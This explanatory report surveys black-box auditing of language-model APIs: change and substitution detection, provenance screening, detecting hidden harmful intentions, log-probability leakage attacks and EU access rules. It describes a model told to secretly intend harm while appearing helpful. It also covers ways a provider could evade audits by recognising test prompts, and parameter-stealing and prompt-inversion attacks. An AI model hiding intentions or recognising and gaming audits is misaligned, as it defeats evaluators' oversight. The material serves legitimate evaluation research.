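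With prefill, the estimate takes far less sampling, because the auditor can count how often the correct token comes next at each position. Drawing 100 samples at each of 50 positions takes 5,000 short generations. If each correct token has a probability of 0.8, the result is accurate to within a factor of about 1.4, whereas 5,000 full continuations would probably contain no match. The method suits memorised text because the correct tokens appear often in the samples.

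Many commercial interfaces don't let users prefill the start of the model's reply, so Niu and colleagues sent the text so far as an ordinary message and asked for the next word. A chat model may answer that request differently from how it would continue the passage in its own reply.

Whole continuations from commercial models are only weak evidence that a text was in the training data, unless the model has strongly memorised it. Niu and colleagues also tested SaMIA, an older method that samples continuations of a passage and measures how many word sequences they share with the real ending. Its AUC was 0.66 on GPT-5-Chat, 0.63 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.57 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even with the updated WikiMIA passages. Long continuations work badly, according to He and colleagues, because one different word early on can change the rest of the reply, as when a model continues "Donald" with "Duck"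 instead of "Trump".

Oren and colleagues cite earlier findings that tests of memorisation begin to work when the training data contains 10 to 30 copies of a text, and that text is hard to extract once developers have removed duplicates. Likelihood tests can therefore detect that a model trained on a document from far fewer copies than extraction would need.

With text-only access, measuring extraction is *possible at higher cost* for passages that a model reproduces at least once in about 10,000 attempts. It is *ruled out* for much rarer passages unless the interface also offers prefill. Repeated generation has one advantage over log-probabilities, which is that it includes the effect of refusals and of any filter the provider applies to replies, so it measures what a user could extract from the product. A high extraction probability calculated from log-probabilities shows that the model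 has memorised the passage, even if a filter currently keeps users from seeing it.

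## Checking which model is served and whether it has changed

A safety evaluation applies only to the model that answered the evaluator's requests. The provider may later update, replace or, to save money, compress that model, often without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

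Providers' own labels aren't enough to establish whether a model has changed. OpenAI's older interface returns a code with each reply that, according to OpenAI, identifies the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months, using the same prompt and settings each time. One dated version of GPT-4o, which developers treat as fixed, returned 37 different codes. For each of the six model names surveyed, the most common code appeared in at most 19% of replies. Many of the differences probably reflect changes to servers rather than to the model, but an outsider can't tell which ones.

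Evaluators therefore need their own checks, and which ones they can use depends on what they can compare the model with. With a record of the model's earlier replies, they can detect a change. If they have a trusted copy, they can detect a substitute, even if the provider has served the substitute from the start. They can also compare the served model with a suspected parent model to test whether it was derived from that parent.

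### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, uses one token of output per request. The evaluator sends the prompt "x", requests one token with top-k log-probabilities, and repeats this ten times. Later, the evaluator collects ten more readings and compares the two sets. Because the returned values fluctuate, the method compares averages:

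S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens in the returned lists, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the earlier and later readings. If a token is missing from one top-k list, it gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.44, −1.44 and −2.44 at first, and −0.47, −1.38 and −2.50 later. The differences are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.06, so their mean, S, is 0.05. To check whether noise could explain a value this large, the evaluator pools the 20 readings, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S. If only four of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.05 or more, the p-value is 0.004. On a service with noisier readings, the random splits would produce larger differences, and the same S might not be significant.

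Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models, adding noise to their weights or removing some weights. For comparison, they used 100 algebra questions and a two-sample test, which compares two sets of generated replies. The AUC in the table measures how well each method distinguished the altered models from the originals.

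| Method | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024, or fewer | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Two-sample test on text | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of the two-sample test. Its overall advantage over the algebra questions is less certain, because the two confidence intervals overlap. The $0.14 a year pays for only one request per hour, so ten new readings take ten hours to collect. Taking ten readings every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

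All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one small Qwen model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The evaluator sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold. The usual 5% is too high for continuous monitoring, since hourly tests would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months, comparing consecutive 24-hour windows. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule probably misses the smallest changes the method can detect in the laboratory.

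They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One altered the decoded tokens but not their probabilities, which suggests a new tokenizer rather than a new model. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so the true error rates in the field are unknown.

The method misses any change that doesn't affect the first token after "x", such as a setting that shortens replies or a new filter that blocks only certain requests. It also doesn't reveal the cause of a change. A provider could evade it by recognising the one-letter prompt and answering with the old model. The method works only on the 23% of surveyed endpoints that return log-probabilities. Providers have some reason to withhold log-probabilities, which can reveal details of a model's architecture.

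### Comparing text with a trusted copy

If the provider claims to serve an open-weight model, the evaluator can run a trusted copy and needs only text from the provider. In the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator sends 100 ordinary user prompts to the provider, once each, and generates 100 replies to each prompt with the trusted copy. The evaluator then uses the copy to score every reply, including the provider's. Each token's rank is its position in the copy's list of most likely next tokens, and a reply's score is the average of the logarithms of its tokens' ranks.

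Next, the evaluator ranks the provider's reply among the copy's 100 replies to the same prompt. If the two models are identical, the provider's reply is equally likely to have any rank, so about ten of the 100 provider replies should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 25 fall in the tenth with the most surprising tokens, the models probably differ. A standard test of how far the ranks depart from an even spread gives the p-value. The method needs probabilities only from the evaluator's copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) also uses one provider reply per prompt but scores it directly under the claimed model, so the evaluator doesn't need to generate 10,000 local replies.

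*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a two-sample test that compares a provider's text with text from a reference model. The evaluator collects ten replies to each of 25 prompts from both and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but a provider reply and a reference reply match at only 10. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To check whether chance could produce a value that large, the evaluator recomputes the distance for random splits of the pooled replies.

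Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 provider requests each. In their simulation, the provider sent only some requests to a substitute, in order to evade detection. They measured how often each test raised an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate and averaged the result over every possible share of substituted requests. The ranges cover two or three open models:

| Change | Rank test | Two-sample test |
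|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits each | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

A test that couldn't detect changes at all would score about 0.05, so both tests largely failed to detect 8-bit compression. The two-sample test does better with its full 250 replies per side. Gao and colleagues report that it detected a typical case of compression or watermarking 77.4% of the time, though it was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 steps.

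*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results with the same test. On smaller models, the test detected 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time, even when every reply came from the compressed version. On larger models, its detection rate fell to about the false-alarm rate when a fifth of the replies came from the compressed version. Text classifiers trained on 10,000 replies did no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues found log-probabilities more sensitive to such changes, but this method also requires a trusted copy of the model, and the values varied somewhat with the software and hardware.

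Compressing a model to 8 bits often has little effect on its benchmark scores. In Cai and colleagues' tests, it lowered a Llama model's MMLU score from 62.8% to 62.3%. But it may affect refusals more, so a substitution that these tests miss could still matter for safety.

Text tests can also flag trivial differences. One host of a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each reply, and the two-sample test flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%. Even so, text tests are cheap enough to be a useful first check. Gao and colleagues paid less than $1 per audit when they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta released.

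### What is left for a closed model

An outsider has no trusted copy of a closed model, but can compare the model's current replies with its earlier ones. The two-sample test works for this if the evaluator saves a set of replies at the time of the safety evaluation. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive method, B3IT, which uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability.

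When two tokens are nearly tied, a low temperature magnifies small changes in their logits. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one of them by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's share of the replies rises from 50% to 51.2%, and the evaluator would need about 12,500 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At temperature 0.01, its share rises to 99.3%, and a few replies are enough.

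To find border inputs, the evaluator sends many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce different answers. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and noise on the servers make near-ties behave like exact ones. The evaluator records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a baseline, then takes three replies per input at each later check. Three replies to an exactly tied input agree by chance a quarter of the time, but all five sets of replies would do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

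On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best text method had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI confirmed one of them in its public change log, where it recorded redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

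B3IT needs a low temperature, which users of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.6 Flash can't set. It also needs the first word the model writes, which for a reasoning model is the first word of its reasoning trace, so it could not run on two endpoints that hid the trace. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, but they had excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the success rate on expensive flagship models could be much lower.

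Change detection is *possible at higher cost* on endpoints that accept temperature zero and show the first token, though the increase is only a dollar or two a year. It is *possible only with a weaker test* on models with a fixed temperature and a hidden trace. There the evaluator can repeat the two-sample test, which may miss compression and light fine-tuning.

As *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes, tracking border inputs does not establish which model the baseline came from. If a reseller had already swapped the model when the evaluator recorded the baseline, later checks would find no change. *Forty Questions* (2026) offers a rough test of identity from text alone, comparing a model's one-word answers to 40 everyday questions with those of known models. The test identified the right model out of 94 92.5% of the time. Of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, 92 matched their claimed model.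 One advertised as Llama 4 Maverick matched Gemma 4, and its billed token counts also fitted Gemma. The provider maintained that it was serving Llama.

A determined provider could defeat any of these tests by recognising an audit and answering it with the original model. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can rule this out on its own and proposes cryptographic proofs that tie each reply to a particular model. Cai and colleagues favour secure hardware that certifies which code and weights it ran. In their test of an 8-billion-parameter model, using this hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. Both approaches need the provider's cooperation but let it keep a closed model's weights private.

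### Screening for descendants of a known model

Sometimes people need to know which model another was built from. If researchers find a backdoor in an open model, for example, regulators may want to know which commercial services run models built from it. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (ICML 2026), Kim and Lee studied an auditor who can't choose the prompts and sees only a service's ordinary replies. They tested 182 model variants from six families, using a score based on the likelihood of whole sequences.

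The score separated descendants of a known model from similar models in the same family with an AUROC between 0.85 and 1.00. It required only one log-probability per returned token, the smallest disclosure tested that allowed this screening. A provider could therefore support the screening without offering top-k lists or scoring supplied text.

Kim and Lee recommend the method for triage, not as proof. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services run descendants of the suspect model. With an AUROC of 0.85 and bell-shaped score distributions, a middle threshold would catch about 38 of the 50 but flag about 220 others. The score also could not identify which derivative a service was running or reconstruct the family tree, and adversarial system prompts defeated it.

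Determining which models were fine-tuned from which requires more access. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) requires an interface that scores any text the auditor supplies, and sample texts for each task on which a developer might have fine-tuned the models.

Kim and Lee's screening signal disappeared without log-probabilities, so passive screening with this score is *ruled out* under text-only access. Comparing the text of replies still works if the auditor knows the prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* describes a test for whether one model is derived from another, which checks whether their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were truly derived.

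Auditors can also estimate the missing log-probabilities by repeated sampling, but this can take many samples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) does this for a developer that has a record of its model's training data and suspects that another company's model derives from that model. The experiment generated up to 16 short samples for each of 3 million text openings, or as many as 48 million in total. The estimates can be rough because they only have to rank the texts in nearly the right order.

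### Detecting hidden intentions with an open base model

Even if the provider serves the right model, a hidden instruction could give it an aim that its replies don't openly reveal. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) looks for such aims using a different model's log-probabilities. The audited model supplies only text, as in the calibration tests with stand-in models.

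Amram told Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small open chat model, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed answers that contained telltale words or that a judge model flagged as harmful or unusual, leaving answers that looked ordinary.

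An open base model, which has had no training as an assistant, then scored each answer x to question q after two different introductions. One described an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and the other described a neutral assistant. The evidence from one answer is

Λ = log P(x | harmful introduction, q) − log P(x | neutral introduction, q)

A value of 0.7 means that the harmful introduction makes the answer about twice as likely. One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the values for 30 answers. The total distinguished the secretly harmful model from the same model without the hidden prompt, with an AUC of 0.94. When Amram asked GPT-4.1 to judge which prompt had produced the answers, its AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing. The chat model that had written the answers scored 0.36.

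The base model can come from a different family than the audited model. A Qwen base model scored 0.82 on the Olmo answers, while Qwen's chat model scored 0.61, even though it had the exact hidden prompts. This matters for closed models, because outsiders can't run their base versions.

Part of the 0.94 may come from detecting that the model had any unusual system prompt. An introduction that mentioned only an unspecified hidden intention worked just as well, but it also flagged a model that had been openly told to love owls. In a harder comparison, between a secret wish to harm the user and a secret wish to befriend them, the base model still had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4.1. The base model must therefore also detect something about the kind of intention.

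The method only compares intentions that the auditor has thought to describe. The list can't include an ordinary helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model scores that description as the best fit for almost anything a chat model writes. The scores also overstate the strength of the evidence, so an auditor can't read a high total directly as the probability that the model has a given intention. Amram tested only models with about 7 billion parameters and gave them their intentions through prompts. An intention that a developer had trained into a model might leave different traces, or none that this method can detect.

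The audited model's own log-probabilities would be far more informative. Given ten answers and six candidate prompts, the Olmo base model picked the right prompt 50% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Amram identified every hidden intention by using the log-probabilities of the chat model that wrote the answers, under the real prompts. With text-only access, this audit is therefore *possible only with a weaker test*. To match the stronger result, an auditor would need an interface that scores supplied text and would already have to know the exact wording of the candidate prompts.

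## What providers reveal when they release log-probabilities

A model computes log-probabilities whether or not its provider returns them, so withholding them saves almost no computation. The reason to withhold them is that they reveal details of the model's design, can help outsiders recover its hidden instructions, and give competitors better material for training a copy. Researchers also keep finding new ways to exploit log-probabilities, and a later method could extract more from records that outsiders have already saved. A cautious provider might therefore withhold them even if today's attacks do little damage.

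### Why the scores reveal a model's width

Before it chooses a token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The final layer, a table W with one row per token in the vocabulary, multiplies the hidden state h to give the logits:

z = W h

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that a model's logits lie in a space with no more dimensions than the model's width. For example, the smallest LLaMA model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its 32,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers.

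Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its logits are (1, 0, 2, 1) after one prompt and (0, 1, 1, 3) after another. After a third prompt they are (2, 1, 5, 5), which is twice the first list plus the second. Every further list will be a combination of the first two, so an outsider can infer that the width is 2. With a real model, an outsider collects lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. Log-probabilities work as well as logits because the two differ only by a constant within each list, which the outsider can remove by subtracting the list's average.

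The interfaces of early 2024 returned only a few log-probabilities per position, but they also accepted a logit bias. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the bias to see the rest. They added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the likeliest token, R. For each raised token i, the returned log-probabilities y give the original difference in logits:

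zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

With a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes about 25,000 requests per prompt. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to try it on its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
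| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. The recovered final layers matched the real ones except for an unknown linear transformation. In the smallest LLaMA model, the final layer has about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the model. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers.

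Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000. Their measurements pointed to a value between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty responses would inflate the count. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about as many for each token. A competitor would like to know the parameter count, but this estimate depends on guesses about both the width and the model's similarity to others of that width.

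OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack. OpenAI had already removed a more useful feature in 2023, when it stopped users from combining log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt along with the reply. The combination let users get log-probabilities for text they supplied. The attack would also have needed fewer requests with it, because one request could have returned values at every position in a long prompt.

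### Numerical precision and hidden prompts

The log-probabilities from even one response can reveal something about how a provider runs its model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues infer the precision at which a model stores its logits in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026). Many models use BF16, a 16-bit number format with much coarser steps than the 32-bit FP32.

The steps remain visible because log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits. In an example from the accompanying article, *precision extraction*, the returned values −1.012399 and −2.371774 differ by 1.359375, or exactly 174/128. One such difference could be a coincidence, but 20 values would almost certainly not all fit the same grid by chance. The size of the steps varies with the size of the logit, so the method tries every value BF16 can store for the first logit, at most 65,536, and checks whether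 the other 19 then fit too, which takes milliseconds.

The results suggest that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The article describes this as a relatively minor leak because it reveals only the format of the logits, not how the provider trained or served the rest of the model.

A leak of the system prompt could matter more to a provider's customers, who may put private information there. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* describes a method that recovers hidden prompts from a model's next-token probabilities over several steps of a reply.

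### What probabilities add to copying

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If the student is trained only on the teacher's text, it learns which token the teacher picked at each position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in this case the training target gives that token all the probability. With log-probabilities, the student also learns how likely the teacher rated the alternatives.

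In the first section's four-token example, one response with log-probabilities would give the student all four probabilities. A developer with only text would need about 2,300 samples to estimate the largest, 0.644, with a standard error of 0.01. The advantage is much smaller in practice, because a student also learns from thousands of similar positions in other texts.

With probabilities, a developer can also train the student on text the student writes itself. The teacher scores the text, and the developer trains the student to move closer to the teacher's probabilities. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed interfaces don't expose the values this requires. An interface that scored supplied text would expose at least some of them, so the access evaluators miss most would also help developers who want to copy the model.

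Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much each kind of access helps. They fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this skill to a student that started from the same base model:

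| What the student learned from | Student's accuracy | Share of the teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k scores on the problems | 8.8% | 12% |
| All logits on the problems | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |
| Written solutions and logits | 45.7% | 103% |

The students in the first two rows were not trained on the teacher's worked solutions, which probably explains why they did so much worse than the one that was. For a provider that already sells text, the relevant comparison is between the last two rows, where adding logits raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Each method was run three times, with a spread of about one point between runs. On a programming task, students trained on scores alone recovered about 45% of the teacher's gain, while those trained on its text recovered all of it.

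These experiments show that text alone can transfer nearly all of a narrow skill. But they used one very small teacher and a student that already shared most of its weights, so they don't show how much log-probabilities would help someone copy a leading commercial model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that developers routinely train smaller open models on reasoning text sampled from frontier models. If the pattern in these experiments holds for larger models, hiding the reasoning trace protects a provider more than hiding the log-probabilities of its answers.

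### What providers have said about their reasons

The companies themselves have said little publicly. OpenAI's error message, which a developer quotes in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, states that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models" and gives no reason.

Two older statements are more informative. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it withheld details of the model's architecture because of competition and the safety implications of large models. Carlini and colleagues, who included staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote that both companies changed their interfaces in response to the attack. Neither explains why the companies later withdrew log-probabilities from their newest models.

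Other explanations are guesses by outsiders. *Precision extraction* attributes the withdrawal to known vulnerabilities. The contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* who claimed that OpenAI altered the returned values suspects this is also why the company dropped the feature. Providers may also have seen little use in log-probabilities, which for a reasoning model describe only one of many possible traces.

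### What leaks without them

A provider that returns only one log-probability per token still reveals some of its model's design. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's width without logit bias or top-k lists. They use strange prompts that make many next tokens plausible, and sample from each prompt up to a million times to collect log-probabilities for the same set of tokens across thousands of prompts. As in the older attacks, they then look for the point at which further prompts stop adding dimensions to the data. They also estimate the number of layers from response times for prompts of different lengths, and the total number of parameters from those times and the width.

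On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and size had average errors of up to about 53%, even when the researchers supplied the correct width. Each attack used between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens. At $1 per million tokens, the median attack would cost about $400,000. The method also needs one log-probability per generated token, and the tests used a temperature of 2. GPT-6 Astra offers neither, so this result shows that partial restrictions are weak but doesn't show that withholding log-probabilities completely is.

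Even if a provider releases no log-probabilities, a competitor can estimate a model's size roughly from its text output. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this by asking 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model can't work out the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning, so it has to store such facts in its parameters, and larger models store more of them. Li fitted this relationship on 93 open models. The estimates have a 90% prediction interval of about a factor of three in either direction, and they are too low for models that refuse many questions.

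Logit bias leaks information even if the interface returns only the chosen token. The older attacks could use it to recover the differences between logits. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recover the logits' actual values, which even a complete list of log-probabilities does not contain. Their method exploits the fact that computers round sums more coarsely as numbers grow. It needs at most 52 requests to recover a pair of logits, provided the logits don't fluctuate. On three widely used server programs, it worked for all 128 test inputs to a small Qwen model. To prevent the leak, they propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias, which preserved the model's choices in their tests.

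Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak does more good than harm, because knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor build a better one and the same data lets customers detect unannounced changes. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer. Withholding log-probabilities is therefore easier to justify as a precaution against future attacks than as a response to known ones.

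### How safeguards affect evaluations

**Rounding** can leave one evaluation intact and ruin another. Suppose a model gives the right letter on a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.62. The same model would begin a certain harmful reply with probability 0.0001, then write each of the remaining 199 tokens with probability 0.96. The provider rounds the log-probability of every token, and the evaluator converts the results back:

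| Rounded to the nearest | Probability of the right letter | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| not rounded | 0.620 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 0.619 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Rounding to 0.1 barely changes the multiple-choice score, and over hundreds of questions such errors mostly cancel. The same rounding makes the harmful reply look about 3,400 times as likely as it is, because 199 of its tokens have a probability of 0.96, and the logarithm of 0.96 is −0.041, which rounds to zero, so those tokens all count as certain. If the provider added up the exact values and rounded only the total, the error would be at most about 5%. Rounding to 0.01 distorts evaluations much less but may not hide the number format, because BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

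**Noise** has a similar effect. *Precision extraction* acknowledges that random noise entirely defeats its method. To protect the final layer, the noise has to stay the same whenever someone repeats a prompt, or an attacker could average it away. Carlini and colleagues found that larger amounts of this kind of noise made the recovered layer less accurate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, a test with 300 multiple-choice questions loses almost no precision. But the log-probability of a 200-token reply is off by about 1.4, which changes its probability by a factor of four, and repeating the request doesn't help. Comparing a model with its earlier version would still work, because the same noise appears in both measurements and cancels.

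Top-k limits hardly affect multiple-choice tests. In *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (2026), Sneiderman shortened the log-probability lists from four self-hosted models and found the same calibration error with five values as with about 99,000. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), lists of the 200 most likely tokens lacked at least one answer letter on 21% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but the missing letters had negligible probability.

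The limits matter more for open-ended text. Sneiderman found that 20 values left out more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five. The average share missing was 17.6% for Nie and colleagues' small mathematics model. A rare harmful opening is likely to be in the missing part, so the evaluator can find only an upper bound on its probability.

Banning the use of log-probabilities together with logit bias makes the 2024 attack about ten times as expensive, according to Carlini and colleagues. Most evaluations would not be affected, since they use only one of the two settings. The ban would prevent an evaluator from measuring a token outside the top 20 by raising it with a bias and then subtracting the bias, as the attackers did. Scoring supplied text would replace that measurement. A provider can also disguise a model's width by adding artificial dimensions to the final layer.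 Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look like a model with a width of 1,024, using additions too small to materially affect its predictions.

**Query caps** work best when the provider knows who is asking. On a public interface, an attacker can spread requests over many accounts, and a competitor can buy access. With a few vetted evaluators, a provider can set individual limits, log requests, and require confidentiality. A multiple-choice test takes 300 requests and the test for a leaked benchmark takes about 2,600, while the attack that found the widths of OpenAI's models took between roughly 2 million and 40 million. A cap of 100,000 requests would allow both evaluations and block that attack.

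The right cap on requests depends on what each request returns. If it returns all the logits at one position, slightly more than 4,096 requests reveal a width of 4,096, so any evaluator with full logits can probably find the width. If it returns only the log-probability of one supplied continuation, an attacker would have to fill in a table of about 4,096 prompts by 4,096 tokens, which takes roughly 17 million requests. If the provider returns 20 exact values, a single response is enough to reveal the number format, so no cap can protect it.

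**Computing the statistic on the provider's side** reveals the least. The evaluator sends the texts and the formula, and the provider returns only the result, such as the average score on a test or the p-value for a leaked benchmark. The evaluator has to trust the provider's calculation and can't inspect individual questions. Researchers discovered through such inspection that a model's first-token answer often differs from its written one. The evaluator can partly check the provider's results by including a few prompts with replies common enough to estimate their probabilities by sampling, then comparing the two. This would catch a wrong prompt format or temperature, but not a provider that reports honestly on common replies and falsifies the results for rare ones.

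## What access rules and proposals require

A provider can limit what log-probabilities reveal, for instance by returning only a rounded total, but outside evaluators usually cannot require it to return even that. The European Union has given its Commission the power to require such access to general-purpose AI models. Everyone else relies on voluntary codes, private contracts and proposals, which differ on whether log-probabilities count as basic or advanced access.

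### The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act

*Article 92*, a European Commission page with the text of the EU AI Act as amended in July 2026, sets out when the Commission can demand access to a model. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information already gathered is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. For either purpose, the Commission may request access through APIs (the interfaces programs use to send requests to a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that fails to give access can be fined. The article doesn't mention log-probabilities.

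Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds the detail. The Commission makes each request in a decision, which has to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, along with a deadline. The decision may also set minimum requirements for speed and volume. The access may include:

- APIs
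- internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- inspecting and modifying the system's state during an interaction with the model

The power may also extend to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Neither logits nor log-probabilities are on the list, but the power almost certainly covers them. Anyone who can run the weights can compute log-probabilities, and a provider's own researchers can presumably read them.

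The wording of the decision will therefore determine what an evaluator receives. If the decision requires only API access, the provider could offer the interface its customers use, which may return nothing but text. The regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", but the provider could argue that repeated sampling is an appropriate method. That argument would be reasonable for a multiple-choice test but wrong for a failure that occurs once in ten million responses.

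The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supported this power, because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also asked for explicit access to versions of the model without safety measures and for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity. The final Article 2 contains neither, although a decision could probably include both.

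These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints. They do not give university groups, or the private organisations that test most new models before release, any right of access.

### Logits in the Code of Practice

Outside evaluators have a better claim under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that turns the Act's duties for the most capable models into specific commitments. Signatories commit in Appendix 3.4 to giving evaluation teams "adequate access", including, as appropriate, access to a model's logits or other raw outputs, activations (its internal activity), gradients, and reasoning traces. Appendix 3.5 extends the same access to independent external evaluators, although Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes it as a provision for a company's in-house evaluators.

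The Code qualifies this commitment with the words "as appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing a systemic risk. An evaluator who wants log-probabilities therefore has to show that the evaluation needs them. This would be hard for a multiple-choice test, where repeated sampling works almost as well, and easy for a test that looks for a failure occurring once in 100,000 replies.

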